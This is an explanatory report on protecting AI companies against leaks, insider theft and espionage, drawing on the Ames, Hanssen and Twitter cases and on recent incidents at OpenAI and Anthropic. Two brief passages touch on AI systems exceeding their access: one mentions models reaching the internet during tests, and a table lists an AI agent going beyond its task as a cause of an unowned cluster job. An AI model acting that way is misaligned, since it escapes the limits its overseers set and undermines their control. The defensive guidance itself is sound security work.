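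In 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had published a key on GitHub that let anyone send questions to dozens of private models, some apparently built for Elon Musk's other companies. A firm that searches for leaked keys warned the employee on 2 March but did not warn xAI's security team, and the key still worked on 30 April.

The company should cancel a leaked key before investigating, because it cannot know who has copied the key. Short-lived credentials limit the harm from a leak but do not prevent misuse by an intruder who is already inside the program that requests them.

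### Unused accounts

Unused accounts are a security weakness because nobody notices strange activity on them. The intruders who shut down Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel network, in 2021 got in through an old remote-access account that had no multi-factor login. In late 2023 Russian intelligence hackers guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account, also without multi-factor login, and from there reached the email of senior executives. These cases show that the weakness matters, but no study has measured how many break-ins organisations prevent by regularly removing unused accounts.

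Even a good exit procedure misses some accounts. If 750 people leave a company each year and the procedure misses 2% of them, 15 more accounts stay live every year. Comparing the list of accounts with the list of current staff and contractors each month will find these. It won't find accounts that belong to programs, so each of those needs a named owner who confirms every few months that it is still necessary. The company can disable any account unused for 45 days, then see whether anyone complains before deleting it.

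In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, lists forgotten permissions among the long-standing weaknesses that AI makes easier to find and exploit. An intruder's AI agents can test thousands of old accounts in the time a person would need to test a few, so a company can no longer count on neglected accounts going unnoticed.

### Suppliers

In Verizon's 2025 report, 30% of breaches involved a third party, double the previous year's share, though part of the rise may come from how Verizon defined the term. Connections between services are a particular problem. In August 2025 attackers stole tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot, and used them to copy customer records from hundreds of companies that had connected the chatbot to their Salesforce databases. The attackers did not need the companies' logins, because the tokens carried permission the companies had already granted.

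Staff can limit what each supplier's software can reach by listing every connected service, removing the connections nobody needs, and reducing the permissions of the rest. A tool that schedules meetings, for example, does not need to read every Slack channel. The company should also ask suppliers to report breaches within a day or two, and have a way to disconnect each supplier quickly. After a breach at any supplier, it should work out what the stolen data reveals and change those details. If Anthropic had changed its naming pattern after the Mercor breach, the group might not have found Mythos Preview, though a login that admitted only approved users would have been a much better defence.

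Many companies send suppliers a long questionnaire about their security. The answers describe what the supplier intends or believes, and there is little evidence that they predict breaches. Testing the connection itself is more informative, but contracts often forbid customers to attack a supplier's product, and a small AI company may have little power to negotiate. Security specialists quoted in TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* called Cathedral's break-in a basic lapse in security hygiene around outside software. The criticism is a little harsh if the suppliers had not known about the flaws, but Anthropic controlled how much each product could access.

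Suppliers can create other dangers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the mistake that let its models reach the internet during tests was in a third party's evaluation environment.

### When a stolen account looks like an insider

Suppose that in one year five employees steal files, and intruders take over 20 other employees' accounts to do the same. The insider threat programme flags all 25 accounts, but 80% of them belong to innocent employees. If better login and device checks prevent 90% of the takeovers, the programme flags only seven accounts, and five of them belong to real thieves. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how basic security practice makes the programme more accurate without any change to its monitoring.

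Basic security against outsiders also strengthens the evidence in insider investigations. If an account is protected only by a password, an accused engineer can reasonably say that somebody else used it. If the login requires a security key and a registered laptop, that explanation is less likely, though malware on the laptop or a stolen token could still explain the activity. Whoever reviews an alert should check the device, location and session before treating the account's owner as a suspect.

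### States and permitted access

*Closing the AI Security Gap* judges that leading AI companies are at roughly RAND's security level 3, which is too low to stop the more capable states. This is one commentator's judgement, although it agrees with what the Financial Times' unnamed sources said about OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper calls for companies to protect internal models against at least OC4 attackers if those models are more dangerous than anything the company has released.

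A capable state can get around most of the routine measures. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read the email of officials at the US State and Commerce Departments. Microsoft's systems accepted the tokens as genuine, so the hackers did not need the victims' passwords or second factors. The State Department noticed the intrusion only because it had paid for more detailed logs and written its own rule to search them.

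Basic security still makes theft harder for a state, which could otherwise succeed without using its rarer methods. But AI is making attacks cheaper for everyone else. Hacktron's three researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI and took under 72 hours, according to Infobae. That is well within the $10,000 and several weeks that RAND allows for OC2, its class for a single capable hacker, although the researchers were all skilled professionals. A company that planned its defences around RAND's 2024 ratings should probably assume that weaker attackers can now do more.

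None of these measures stops an employee from misusing access that the company has given them, as Ding did at Google.

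## Recording and reporting unexplained events

An engineer who explains a training method to a competitor over dinner sets off no alert, because nothing unusual happens on the company's systems. The first sign may come months later, when the competitor's model does something its developers should not yet know how to do. Counterintelligence officers call such a sign an anomaly. If the company has nowhere to record anomalies, an employee who notices one has to decide alone whether it matters.

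The US Defense Department takes its rules on anomalies from a White House memorandum of August 1996, two years after the FBI arrested the CIA officer Aldrich Ames for spying for Moscow. The memorandum defines an anomaly as a foreign power's activity or knowledge that departs from the expected norm and suggests that the power knows national security information. The department's *Countering Espionage, International Terrorism, and the Counterintelligence (CI) Insider Threat* (2012) gives each of its parts five working days to report an anomaly to the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency analyses the reports and refers those that warrant investigation to a military counterintelligence service or the FBI.

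Under this definition, an anomaly concerns what an outsider seems to know, often with no explanation of how they learned it, whereas a software alert concerns the behaviour of an account or device on the company's own network, so there is usually somebody to ask about it. Software can raise an alert by applying a rule, but recognising that a stranger's question was too well informed usually takes a person who knows the work. The journalist Beverly Cooper reports that Mark Nehmer, a defence counterintelligence official, told a conference that analysts should automate log review, but that finding anomalies goes far beyond log data.

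A company needs a wider definition than the memorandum's because it faces threats from competitors as well as foreign states. It should also record unexplained events on its premises and systems before anyone knows whether an outsider is involved. Similarly, a Department of Defense handout lists unexplained user accounts and unexplained stores of encrypted data among the things staff must report.

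### The losses that Ames caused

In June 1985 Ames gave the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, documents that identified more than ten of the CIA and FBI's most valuable Soviet sources. By the autumn of 1986 the CIA knew that as many as 30 operations had failed or run into trouble, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). The speed of the arrests was also strange, because CIA specialists expected the KGB to protect a spy inside the agency by not arresting everyone he named at once.

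The CIA noticed the losses within months but tried to explain them one at a time. In early 1986 a senior official reviewed the cases and concluded, in nine or ten pages, that problems within each case could account for its loss. Each explanation may have been plausible, but it was not plausible that so many sources had been lost for unrelated reasons. Suppose an agency has 30 sources, each with a 5% chance a year of getting caught through their own mistakes (these figures are invented). The agency should expect to lose one or two a year. The chance of losing ten or more in a year is about one in a million.

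Investigators also looked for a single cause other than a serving officer. Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA employee who had defected, could explain fewer than half of the losses. Tests of the agency's communications found nothing. In 1987 a task force spent months on a claim that a US Marine guard had let the KGB into the embassy in Moscow, until the man who made the claim withdrew it. The KGB added false explanations, including a message in June 1988 that blamed five of the losses on poor work by the sources or their CIA handlers. Some officers thought the problem had stopped, because newer sources seemed to be surviving.

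The CIA's task force had four members and drew up no formal list of suspects. It also did not fully compare the lost cases with those that had survived, which might have shown what the lost ones had in common.

The FBI had lost two of its best Soviet sources in the same period. It found that as many as 250 people in its Washington field office alone probably knew about these sources, but it investigated none of those people. Its final report in September 1987 said there was no evidence of a spy in the FBI. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997), that report did not disclose how limited the FBI's investigation had been, or that the CIA was suffering similar losses.

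The two agencies discussed the losses at several conferences but did not start a joint investigation until 1991. The inspector general thought that a joint investigation in 1987 or 1988 would probably have made Ames a suspect. Only about 40 CIA employees had access to all the lost cases. Bank records already showed that Ames had deposited large amounts of cash on the business day after several meetings with a Soviet diplomat, but nobody asked for the records until the summer of 1992.

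### What colleagues noticed

Several of Ames's colleagues had noticed something odd. In Rome, where he served from 1986 to 1989, one of his subordinates searched the office database and concluded that he was not reporting all his meetings with a Soviet official, but she told no senior manager. The station's security officer raised Ames's drinking and spending with the senior CIA officer there, but Ames had let people believe that his wife's family was rich, and nobody recorded either concern in his file.

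In November 1989 a colleague who knew Ames and his wife well reported that Ames had suddenly become wealthy. The colleague also knew that Ames had had access to the lost cases and that his wife's family had little money. An investigator soon found that Ames had bought a $540,000 house with no recorded mortgage, and the Treasury found three large cash transactions. The investigator then left for a two-month training course, nobody took over, and other leads had to be followed when the investigator returned. The bank records that exposed Ames arrived in August 1992, 33 months after the tip.

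Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off between 1979 and 2001. In August 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer, and reported this and other suspicions to a supervisor in Chicago. He and the supervisor later remembered the conversation very differently. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's report on the case, *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating the Espionage Activities* (2003), concluded that the supervisor had heard enough to justify following up. The supervisor dismissed the report, partly because no policy required him to pass it on. The FBI had no central place for collecting such reports.

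Hanssen's security violations also went almost unrecorded. He disclosed sensitive information to a Soviet defector, broke into colleagues' computers, and later tried to install password-cracking software on an FBI machine. He said he had broken in to demonstrate a security flaw, and that he needed the cracking software to connect a colour printer. None of this went into his personnel or security file, so someone who heard about the latest violation had no way to connect it with the earlier ones.

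The FBI searched for Hanssen for years at the wrong agency. It pursued a CIA officer, whom it has since exonerated, and did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees until late 2000. The losses of the two FBI sources in the 1980s also show the risk of accepting the first adequate explanation. Ames betrayed both sources in June 1985, and Hanssen betrayed them again that October. After catching Ames, investigators could correctly attribute the losses to him, but that explanation did not reveal that there was a second spy.

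These clues look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, because the inquiries mainly describe observations that turned out to matter. In 1988 a CIA employee reported an officer other than Ames for spending far more than a CIA salary could cover. The investigation took a year and occupied the only investigator working on the lost sources, and the money turned out to be an inheritance from the officer's spouse. The tip about Ames came soon afterwards and looked much the same, which may be one reason it got so little attention.

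### What might happen at an AI company

| Event | Possible innocent causes | First checks |
|---|---|---|
| A rival uses an unpublished method | Independent discovery; a paper or talk with the same idea | Search papers, patents and talks; compare small details of the two versions |
| A stranger asks a very precise question about an unreleased project | A press leak; a colleague's remark; a good guess | Write down the exact words; search for the details in public sources |
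| An unfamiliar device turns up in a meeting room | Forgotten equipment; a contractor's sensor | Photograph it without moving it; ask the building and IT teams |
| A job that nobody owns runs on the computing cluster | A former employee's scheduled task; a mislabelled test; an AI agent that went beyond its task | Find the account that started it, the data it read and where the output went |

A rival's use of the same method is the hardest of these to interpret, because competing laboratories often have the same idea within weeks of each other. A match in arbitrary details is better evidence of copying than a match in the idea itself. Suppose a training recipe contains three settings, each with 20 values that would work equally well. A rival who found the method independently would match all three by chance about once in 8,000 times (20^3). The company can make this comparison only if the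 rival publishes its settings or an employee learns them legitimately. Even a match wouldn't prove that files were taken, because a former employee might have remembered the settings.

The first decision about a suspicious device is whether to remove it. Leaving it in place may reveal who comes back for it. OpenAI installed a camera after finding the recorder that Alfozan allegedly planted. If the device stays, staff have to keep sensitive meetings out of the room without making the reason obvious.

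### Designing the log

The person who noticed an event should write it down the same day, before comparing memories with colleagues. An invented entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | At a conference dinner on 4 March, a stranger asked whether "Larkspur" still used two reward models |
| Who noticed, and when they reported it | A researcher, on 5 March |
| What the outsider seemed to know | The internal name of an unreleased project and one design detail |
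| Who could have known it | 140 employees and two suppliers |
| Innocent causes checked | No public mention found; the name, but not the detail, was on a slide that a supplier saw in January |
| Judgement | Name probably explained; design detail unexplained |
| Owner and next review | Security analyst, 5 April |

The first field should contain only what the person saw or heard. If the researcher writes that "a spy asked about Larkspur", later readers get an opinion instead of the exact question. The judgement field should state how sure the analyst is. "Possibly a supplier" and "the supplier confirmed it" are different findings, but people tend to summarise both as "explained". The CIA's 1986 review had this problem, since it found a possible cause for every loss but did not establish that any of them was the real one.

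A short form helps, because people are more likely to fill in one that takes three minutes. Employees should only need to describe the event. The analyst can add the rest, starting with the easiest checks, and should record any that found nothing so that nobody repeats them. If the analyst finds an innocent explanation, they should add it to the entry and keep the entry in the log, because the explanation may later turn out to be wrong.

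Very few people should be able to read the whole log. Two or three analysts and one lawyer are probably enough at an AI company. The log contains project names and descriptions of weaknesses, and a thief could learn from it what the company has noticed. Hanssen regularly searched the FBI's case system for his own name and address, and in 1999 he found the investigation into his own spying, because staff had uploaded documents that they should have kept out. Anyone can add an entry, but the company's general search tools and AI assistants should not have access to the log, and a separate system should record every time somebody opens it. A report about one of the log's readers should go to someone else, such as a board member.

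One analyst should look at each new entry within a day, mainly to spot anything urgent. Every month, two people can read all the unexplained entries together, including the old ones. They should also go back to the log whenever new information arrives, such as news of a breach at a supplier or the discovery that a former employee kept files, because it may explain earlier entries.

The reviewers should compare what seems to have leaked with what does not, which the CIA's task force did not fully do. Suppose a rival appears to know about methods A, B and C but not the equally useful D and E. If one slide deck covered only A, B and C, it is a more likely source than an engineer who worked on all five.

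Entries stay useful for a long time, since nearly nine years passed between Ames's first approach to the KGB and his arrest. The company can keep the description of an event for as long as the secret matters. It can delete employees' names on the same schedule as its records of closed alerts, unless it has opened a case.

### Combining weak evidence

Unexplained events are most useful when considered together. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that a project has leaked, or odds of 1 to 99. Over the next year it records three events: a stranger uses the project's internal name, a rival describes a similar method, and a job applicant mentions an unpublished detail. Each event is six times as likely if there has been a leak, so each one multiplies the odds by six. One event alone would raise the probability of a leak to about 6%, while all three raise it to about 69%.

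| Events recorded | Odds of a leak | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 6 to 99 | 6% |
| Two | 36 to 99 | 27% |
| Three | 216 to 99 | 69% |

If three employees each know about a different event, each puts the chance of a leak at 6% and may sensibly do nothing. Someone who knows about all three events puts it at 69% and would certainly investigate.

The multiplication is valid only if the events are independent of one another once we know whether there was a leak. They would not be if, for example, a researcher had described the project in a talk that the security team never heard about, and all three outsiders had learned of it there. Suppose there is a 1% chance that such a talk took place, and that it would have caused all three events. Suppose also that, without a talk, each event has a 30% chance if there is a leak and a 5% chance if there is not, which keeps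 the ratio at six.

Without a leak, the chance of seeing all three events is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05^3, or about 1.01%, and nearly all of that comes from the talk. With a leak, it is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.30^3, or about 3.7%. A leak therefore makes the three events together only 3.6 times as likely, not 216 times. Given all three events, the chance of a leak is about 3.5%, which is lower than the table's figure for a single event.

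If a check shows that there was no talk, the estimate returns to 69%. Looking for a single innocent cause that would explain all the events is therefore the most useful check the company can make, and it may take only an afternoon of asking who has spoken about the project outside the company.

The factor of six is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. With a factor of three, three independent events would give a 21% chance of a leak, and with a factor of ten they would give 91%. Each expected event that does not happen lowers the odds of a leak, multiplying them by about 0.74 (0.70 divided by 0.95) on the figures above. The calculation is good enough to decide which project to examine first, but even a high figure does not identify the leaker.

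### Whether people report what they notice

The case of Jack Teixeira is discouraging because his unit put some of its concerns about him in writing, yet some of his colleagues kept the full details from security officials. In September 2022 someone saw him take notes on classified intelligence and put a note in his pocket. His superiors told him to stop. In October they recorded that he might be ignoring the instruction, and in January 2023 a colleague saw him viewing material unrelated to his job. The FBI arrested him that April, and the Air Force later disciplined 15 people.

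In a 2003 study for the Defense Department, Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies found that supervisors and co-workers would report conduct with a clear link to security but were reluctant to report colleagues' personal problems. Companies therefore have good reason to ask about specific events, such as a strange question or an unknown device, which employees can report without accusing anybody.

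The best evidence that staff can detect attacks comes from research on phishing. In their company trial, Daniele Lain and colleagues at ETH Zurich also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. More than 14,000 people took part over 15 months. The first reports of a new campaign arrived within minutes, about two-thirds of the reported messages were phishing, and employees kept reporting throughout the trial.

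Employee reports catch phishing more easily than elicitation, because many people receive the same phishing message. If 100 employees receive it and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the company is almost certain to hear about it. A spy who talks to one researcher at a dinner has only a 10% chance of being reported. If the spy tries ten people, the chance of at least one report rises to 65%, but the company benefits only if it keeps the first report and can recognise a second one.

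Tips are also the most common way for organisations to discover fraud. In 2024 the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported on 1,921 cases its members had investigated. Tips uncovered 43% of them, more than three times as many as internal audit, and about half of the tips came from employees. The figures cover only frauds that somebody discovered. Tips may uncover a smaller share of thefts of secrets, because missing money leaves a gap in the accounts that people can notice and a copied file does not.

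Aviation has one of the best-known systems for reporting small problems before they cause a disaster. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

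The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares a report. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will usually not impose a penalty, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year. NASA warns that nobody can calculate from them how common a problem is, since reporting is voluntary. No controlled test has measured how many accidents the system has prevented. The system does show that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers if they trust whoever receives the report.

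The Defense Department relies more on punishment. *Defense Employees Told to Report Suspicious Activities* (Aftergood, 2011) describes a directive under which staff who fail to report certain activities may face punitive action. A duty to report makes the rule clear, but it may also deter someone who realises months later that they should have reported something. An AI company would do better to copy the aviation system and promise not to punish late reports or honest slips, such as having said too much at a party. It could still discipline someone who deliberately hid a theft.

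### Training staff to recognise approaches

OpenAI warns its staff about spies in training sessions, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried. In one scenario, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and gradually asks about work. Trainers also warn that outsiders may offer money, listen in cafes or try to seduce employees. They tell a story in which a foreign service sent a blonde woman with champagne, then a red-haired woman, then a young man to a US diplomat's hotel room in Russia. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

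In the same sessions, OpenAI tells employees not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case kitchen or cleaning staff are working for somebody else. It repeats the advice often, including on Slack. These details come from people familiar with the training, who described sessions held before Alfozan's arrest.

Memorable spy stories hold people's attention but may lead them to look for the wrong thing. CDSE's *Foreign Collection Methods*, a guide from the US Defense Department's security training centre, lists five methods that account for over 80% of known targeting cases: requests for information, academic solicitation, suspicious network activity, approaches at conferences and trade shows, and solicitation or marketing. An AI researcher is probably much more likely to receive a paid consulting offer or a friendly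 email about a paper than to be targeted for seduction. The 80% figure is itself biased, because emails leave a record, while people who have been seduced may be too embarrassed to report it.

Good training would have employees practise ordinary conversations. People trying to elicit information often flatter an expert, make a deliberate mistake that the expert will want to correct, or appear to share a confidence so that the expert will share one in return. For example, someone might say that a certain method surely can't work above a certain size, and wait for the researcher to disagree. The researcher can answer with something already public, ask why the person wants to know, or change the subject. Afterwards, the researcher should write down the exact question, because it shows what the other person already knew.

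Experiments on spoken deception suggest that warnings work but wear off quickly. Jan-Willem Bullée and colleagues at the University of Twente (2016) had a caller try to persuade university staff to install untrusted software. About 40% of staff who had received no warning complied, compared with about 17% of those warned a week earlier. Staff warned two weeks earlier were no more likely to refuse than those who had received no warning. The study was small, and the caller made one crude request, while a patient spy might take months. But the results support OpenAI's practice of giving frequent reminders rather than a single yearly course.

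### Warnings at OpenAI

A report helps only if someone acts on it, and some OpenAI staff say their warnings changed little. According to the Reuters investigation, several former employees were not surprised when OpenAI disclosed the recorder in its conference room. Staff had warned senior leaders and the board that controls were lax enough for outsiders, including foreign governments, to obtain sensitive information fairly easily. After the 2023 hack, Leopold Aschenbrenner shared a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" with some board members.

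OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed that the security programme was identifying and responding to risks. Two of Reuters' sources said a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, has taken charge of securing the company's internal systems. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced more internal security work.

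The sources are anonymous, and people who felt ignored are more likely to talk to a reporter than people whose concerns the company dealt with. OpenAI may also have acted on some warnings without telling the employees who raised them. Even so, more than three and a half years passed between the first warnings and the transfer of engineers to security work, which is a long delay if the warnings were as specific as the sources say.

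These warnings described general weaknesses, which are harder to deal with than a single strange event. Resolving an entry such as "too many people can read the code" takes more than a few phone calls, and may require months of work by engineers whom other managers want for new products. Such warnings therefore need an owner senior enough to assign those engineers, and a deadline for a decision. The owner can decide to accept the risk, but should write down the reason and tell the person who raised the warning. If the deadline passes without a decision, the warning should go automatically to the board.

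Even small reports deserve an answer within a week or two. The analyst can thank the employee and say whether the event had an innocent cause, without revealing anything about other entries. Employees who hear nothing will probably assume nobody read their report, and may not send another.

A reporting system needs more than written policy and good intentions to keep working. In 2007, six years after Hanssen's arrest, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had created a unit to detect spies among its staff but had still not fully adopted measures to track suspicious behaviour by employees, according to Fox News.

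### Suspicion and false patterns

A log of unexplained events will seem to contain patterns even if nobody has leaked anything. Suppose a company records 200 unexplained events a year, spread at random over 20 projects. Each project will have ten on average, but in about one year in five, at least one project will have 18 or more by chance. A reviewer who notices the cluster may conclude that someone on that project is a spy.

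Lists of people with access mislead in a similar way. If three events concern three different projects, and a random 10% of 5,000 employees can see each project, about five people will have access to all three by coincidence. Someone who looks hard enough at those five will find something that seems suspicious, such as a debt, a foreign relative or a bad mood. In 1988 a CIA investigator who had narrowed a list of 90 employees to ten suspects reported that there were "so many problem personalities" that no one stood out, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence.

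Reviewers can guard against this by writing down what they expect to see before they look. If they suspect a leak from one project, they should state which further events would support the idea and which would count against it. A second person should also argue for the most likely innocent explanation. An AI model can search a long log for similar entries, but it will find coincidences as easily as real connections, so its results need the same checks.

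The CIA's earlier search for a Soviet spy shows how much harm such suspicion can do. In the 1960s and early 1970s James Angleton, the agency's head of counterintelligence, became convinced that the KGB had placed an agent inside it. His staff investigated dozens of loyal officers and found no spy. Several careers ended or stalled, and the government later paid compensation to at least three of the officers. The memory of that search probably made the CIA slower to suspect its own staff when its sources began to disappear in 1985.

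Some security advice encourages the same error. After Alfozan's arrest, Randy Watt, whose firm assesses threats for companies, said that catching one person "means there are half a dozen out there", according to Mint. Nobody has the data to support that ratio. Employees who believe it may start to suspect colleagues who work late or speak another language, and researchers who suspect each other will share less of the information they are allowed to share.

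The company can reduce this risk by asking for reports of events and refusing reports that rest only on someone's nationality, accent or personality. If analysts find an innocent explanation for an entry involving a colleague, they should tell everyone who knew about the suspicion, and the company should restore any access it removed. The CIA officer with the inherited money lost access to sensitive operations even after explaining where the money came from.

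## Investigating a suspicion

An investigation begins when the review panel opens a case on an employee, or when an entry in the log of unexplained events looks like a theft. The company has to find out what happened while the suspect may still be taking files, and without ruining the reputation of someone who may be innocent. It should first secure the evidence, because logs can disappear overnight, and then test innocent explanations before confronting anybody.

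### Who should know

About five people need to know about a suspicion at the start: an investigator, a lawyer, the head of security, one person from personnel, and someone who can stop the logs from being deleted. A rumour can warn a thief or damage an innocent engineer's reputation for years. If each person has a 3% chance of leaking (an invented figure), the chance of a leak is 14% with five people and 60% with 30.

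A small investigating group may include nobody who understands the suspect's work. In that case, the investigator can ask a team leader, for example, which projects used a dataset last month, without mentioning the engineer who opened it. The case file should have a neutral name and be kept in the same restricted storage as the log of unexplained events. The lawyer should keep a list of everyone who knows about the investigation.

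### Preserving logs and devices

Within the first hour, the company should suspend automatic deletion of file records, badge records, emails, office video and employees' AI chat histories. Video is often the most urgent, since many systems record over it after a few weeks. Prosecutors in the Alfozan case rely partly on footage from cameras near the conference room and on questions he allegedly asked a workplace AI tool before the recorder appeared there.

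Opening files on a suspect's laptop can change the dates stored with them, so a specialist should make an exact copy, check that the hashes of the copy and the original match, and lock the original away, keeping a signed record of everyone who handles it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reporting Intellectual Property Crime* (2018), a guide for victims, recommends working only on the copy, so that a defendant cannot claim the company altered the evidence. It also advises companies to write down every step they take and to record interviews on tape or in writing.

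Investigators who find the password to a suspect's personal account should not use it, because opening the account without permission can be a crime. The authorities can ask a court for a warrant instead.

### Testing innocent explanations

Before looking for more evidence of guilt, the investigator should write down at least two innocent explanations, with a fact that would rule out each one. For example, an engineer may have copied files for a new project, in which case the project's start date and the manager's instructions should support that explanation.

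Evidence that fits many explanations deserves little weight. Metz and Mekelburg report that prosecutors said investigators had found several electronic devices in Alfozan's home, but his lawyers replied that these monitored heating, water use and the cat's litter box. The Tom's Guide article *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* reports that questions from an AI chatbot account linked to his wife mentioned the unique network address of the recorder OpenAI had found. This evidence is more specific because few innocent explanations would account for the match, though investigators would still have to show who typed the questions.

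### Cutting access or watching

Cutting off a suspect's access immediately stops further copying from the company's systems, but it does not recover what the suspect already has. It also alerts the suspect, who may then delete files or leave the country.

When Twitter confronted its employee Ali Alzabarah, it stopped his lookups of user data, but prosecutors lost their chance to arrest him. Engadget (2018) says Western officials reportedly warned the company about him in late 2015. According to BuzzFeed News, managers confronted him on 2 December, took his laptop, put him on leave and escorted him out. The U.S. Department of Justice says he left the country the next day and resigned by email on the way.

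OpenAI kept watch for the nine days between finding the recorder and Alfozan's arrest, which allowed it to obtain the camera footage and the second recorder. Prosecutors also say they found photographs of another concealed recorder and notes suggesting that he planned to collect his devices before leaving the company, according to CBS News. If OpenAI had confronted him on the first day, he might have removed any other recorders and brought his flight forward. But he was still coming to the office while OpenAI waited, and could have recorded more meetings.

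Whether to keep watching a suspect or act at once depends largely on how much the suspect can still take. Suppose the suspect really is a thief and has a 10% chance each day of taking another secret worth $20 million, while a week of watching has a 30% chance of exposing an accomplice who would otherwise take secrets worth $50 million. The week has an expected cost of $14 million and an expected benefit of $15 million, so watching is only slightly better. If the company can quietly block large transfers and cut the daily chance of theft to 1%, the expected cost falls to $1.4 million.

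Blocking transfers for the whole team is less likely to alert the suspect than blocking one account. For model weights and other top-tier secrets, cutting the suspect's access at once is usually safer than watching them. Watching makes more sense if there are signs of an accomplice and the company can limit further loss. A lawyer should approve the monitoring for a fixed number of days, with a list of events that would end it early, such as a new download or a one-way flight.

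If the company cuts the employee's access, it should put them on paid leave and say as little as possible to colleagues. An innocent person can then return without having to explain an accusation.

### Lawyers and the interview

A lawyer should join the investigation on its first day, partly because American law generally keeps confidential what employees tell a company's lawyer so that the company can get legal advice. This protection covers the conversation but not the underlying facts, and it belongs to the company. The lawyer must therefore tell employees that the lawyer represents the company and that the company may pass their answers to the authorities.

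Lawyers can also prevent mistakes in collecting evidence. California generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, so a hidden camera there should not record sound. If the FBI asks a company to search an employee's belongings, a court may treat the company as acting for the government, which would make the search subject to constitutional limits.

An early interview can quickly clear an innocent employee, but it also gives a guilty one time to destroy evidence. There is less reason to wait once specialists have copied the employee's devices. The interviewer should show the employee the specific records and ask for an explanation while a second person takes notes. The employee should have time to find documents and speak to their own lawyer.

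### When to call the authorities

The FBI can obtain bank and phone records that a company can't. Twitter's own inquiry found no evidence that Alzabarah had given data to the Saudis, according to Engadget, but the FBI later matched his lookups to phone calls with a Saudi official. Contacting the FBI early also makes search warrants and undercover work possible. The Justice Department's guide adds that federal agents can quickly preserve digital evidence in more than 80 countries.

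A company can report to its local FBI office or to the National Intellectual Property Rights Coordination Center, which brings several agencies together. Prosecutors want to know:

- what the secret is, how it differs from anything in published patents, and roughly what it is worth
- who could reach it, and how the company protected it
- how the company discovered the loss, whom it suspects and why
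- whether a competitor or foreign government stood to benefit

The company can call before it has a complete answer to each question. It should separate what it knows from what it suspects, because the defence may later obtain even its emails to agents.

Prosecutors choose which cases to take, and they are most likely to be interested in those involving foreign actors or very large losses, according to Law360's *When Trade Secret Litigation And Criminal Law Collide* (2025). The law firm Winston & Strawn counted at least seven trade secret prosecutions in Wisconsin since 1997 and considered that high for the state's population. A company that reports a smaller theft may therefore still have to bring its own lawsuit.

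A company should probably call law enforcement the same day about stolen weights, a hidden recording device, signs of a foreign state's involvement or a suspect about to leave the country. It can reasonably spend a day or two ruling out simple errors before reporting an ambiguous download. It should already know whom to call, and the guide recommends getting to know a local FBI agent before anything happens.

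### Reasonable measures

Trade secret law requires a company to take reasonable measures to protect its secrets, and these must be in place before a theft. A policy written afterwards cannot show that the company was protecting the secret at the time.

The Justice Department's checklist covers how many employees had access, whether they needed it, and whether the company marked documents as confidential. It also includes written policies, access logs, training and exit interviews. No company has to take every measure on the list, because courts judge what is reasonable case by case.

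The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Ahmad Abouammo* (2019), the FBI's affidavit in the Twitter case, shows how records of what employees agreed to help investigators. Both employees had signed confidentiality agreements and acknowledged a security handbook that banned sharing user data without approval. Their contracts also forbade outside work that created a conflict of interest. These documents made it hard for either man to claim that he didn't know the rules, though Twitter's systems still let both open data they didn't need for their jobs.

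Ding's lawyer told the jury that Google's documents were not trade secrets because thousands of employees could open them. The jury convicted him anyway, but a company that keeps most of its code in one repository open to employees should expect the same argument, so it should keep dated records of its access limits and any exceptions.

Trade secrets law also does not protect an employee's general knowledge and skill. A researcher who changes jobs may still use what any expert in the field would know, so the company has to describe a secret training method precisely enough to distinguish it from ordinary expertise. Confidentiality agreements should also mention the federal protection for whistleblowers, because without that notice an employer cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee under the federal trade secrets law.

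### Why companies hesitate to report

Prosecutors may leave a victim's name out of a complaint, but the name rarely stays secret for long. The complaint against Alfozan did not name OpenAI, yet the company confirmed its involvement in a statement, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Publicity can worry customers and draw attention to weak controls.

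Reporting also means giving up some control. Prosecutors decide whom to charge and when, and a judge may pause the company's own lawsuit until the criminal case ends. The defence will want to examine the stolen material, but federal law requires courts to protect trade secrets during a case, so the risk of exposing the secret in court is a weaker reason not to report than the loss of control.

Investors are another concern, especially for a company preparing to sell shares. Companies listed in the United States generally have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material, meaning it would matter to investors. The Attorney General can allow a delay for national security reasons. Private companies have more freedom. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the 2023 intrusion because it saw no risk to national security, according to Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták,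 fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024).

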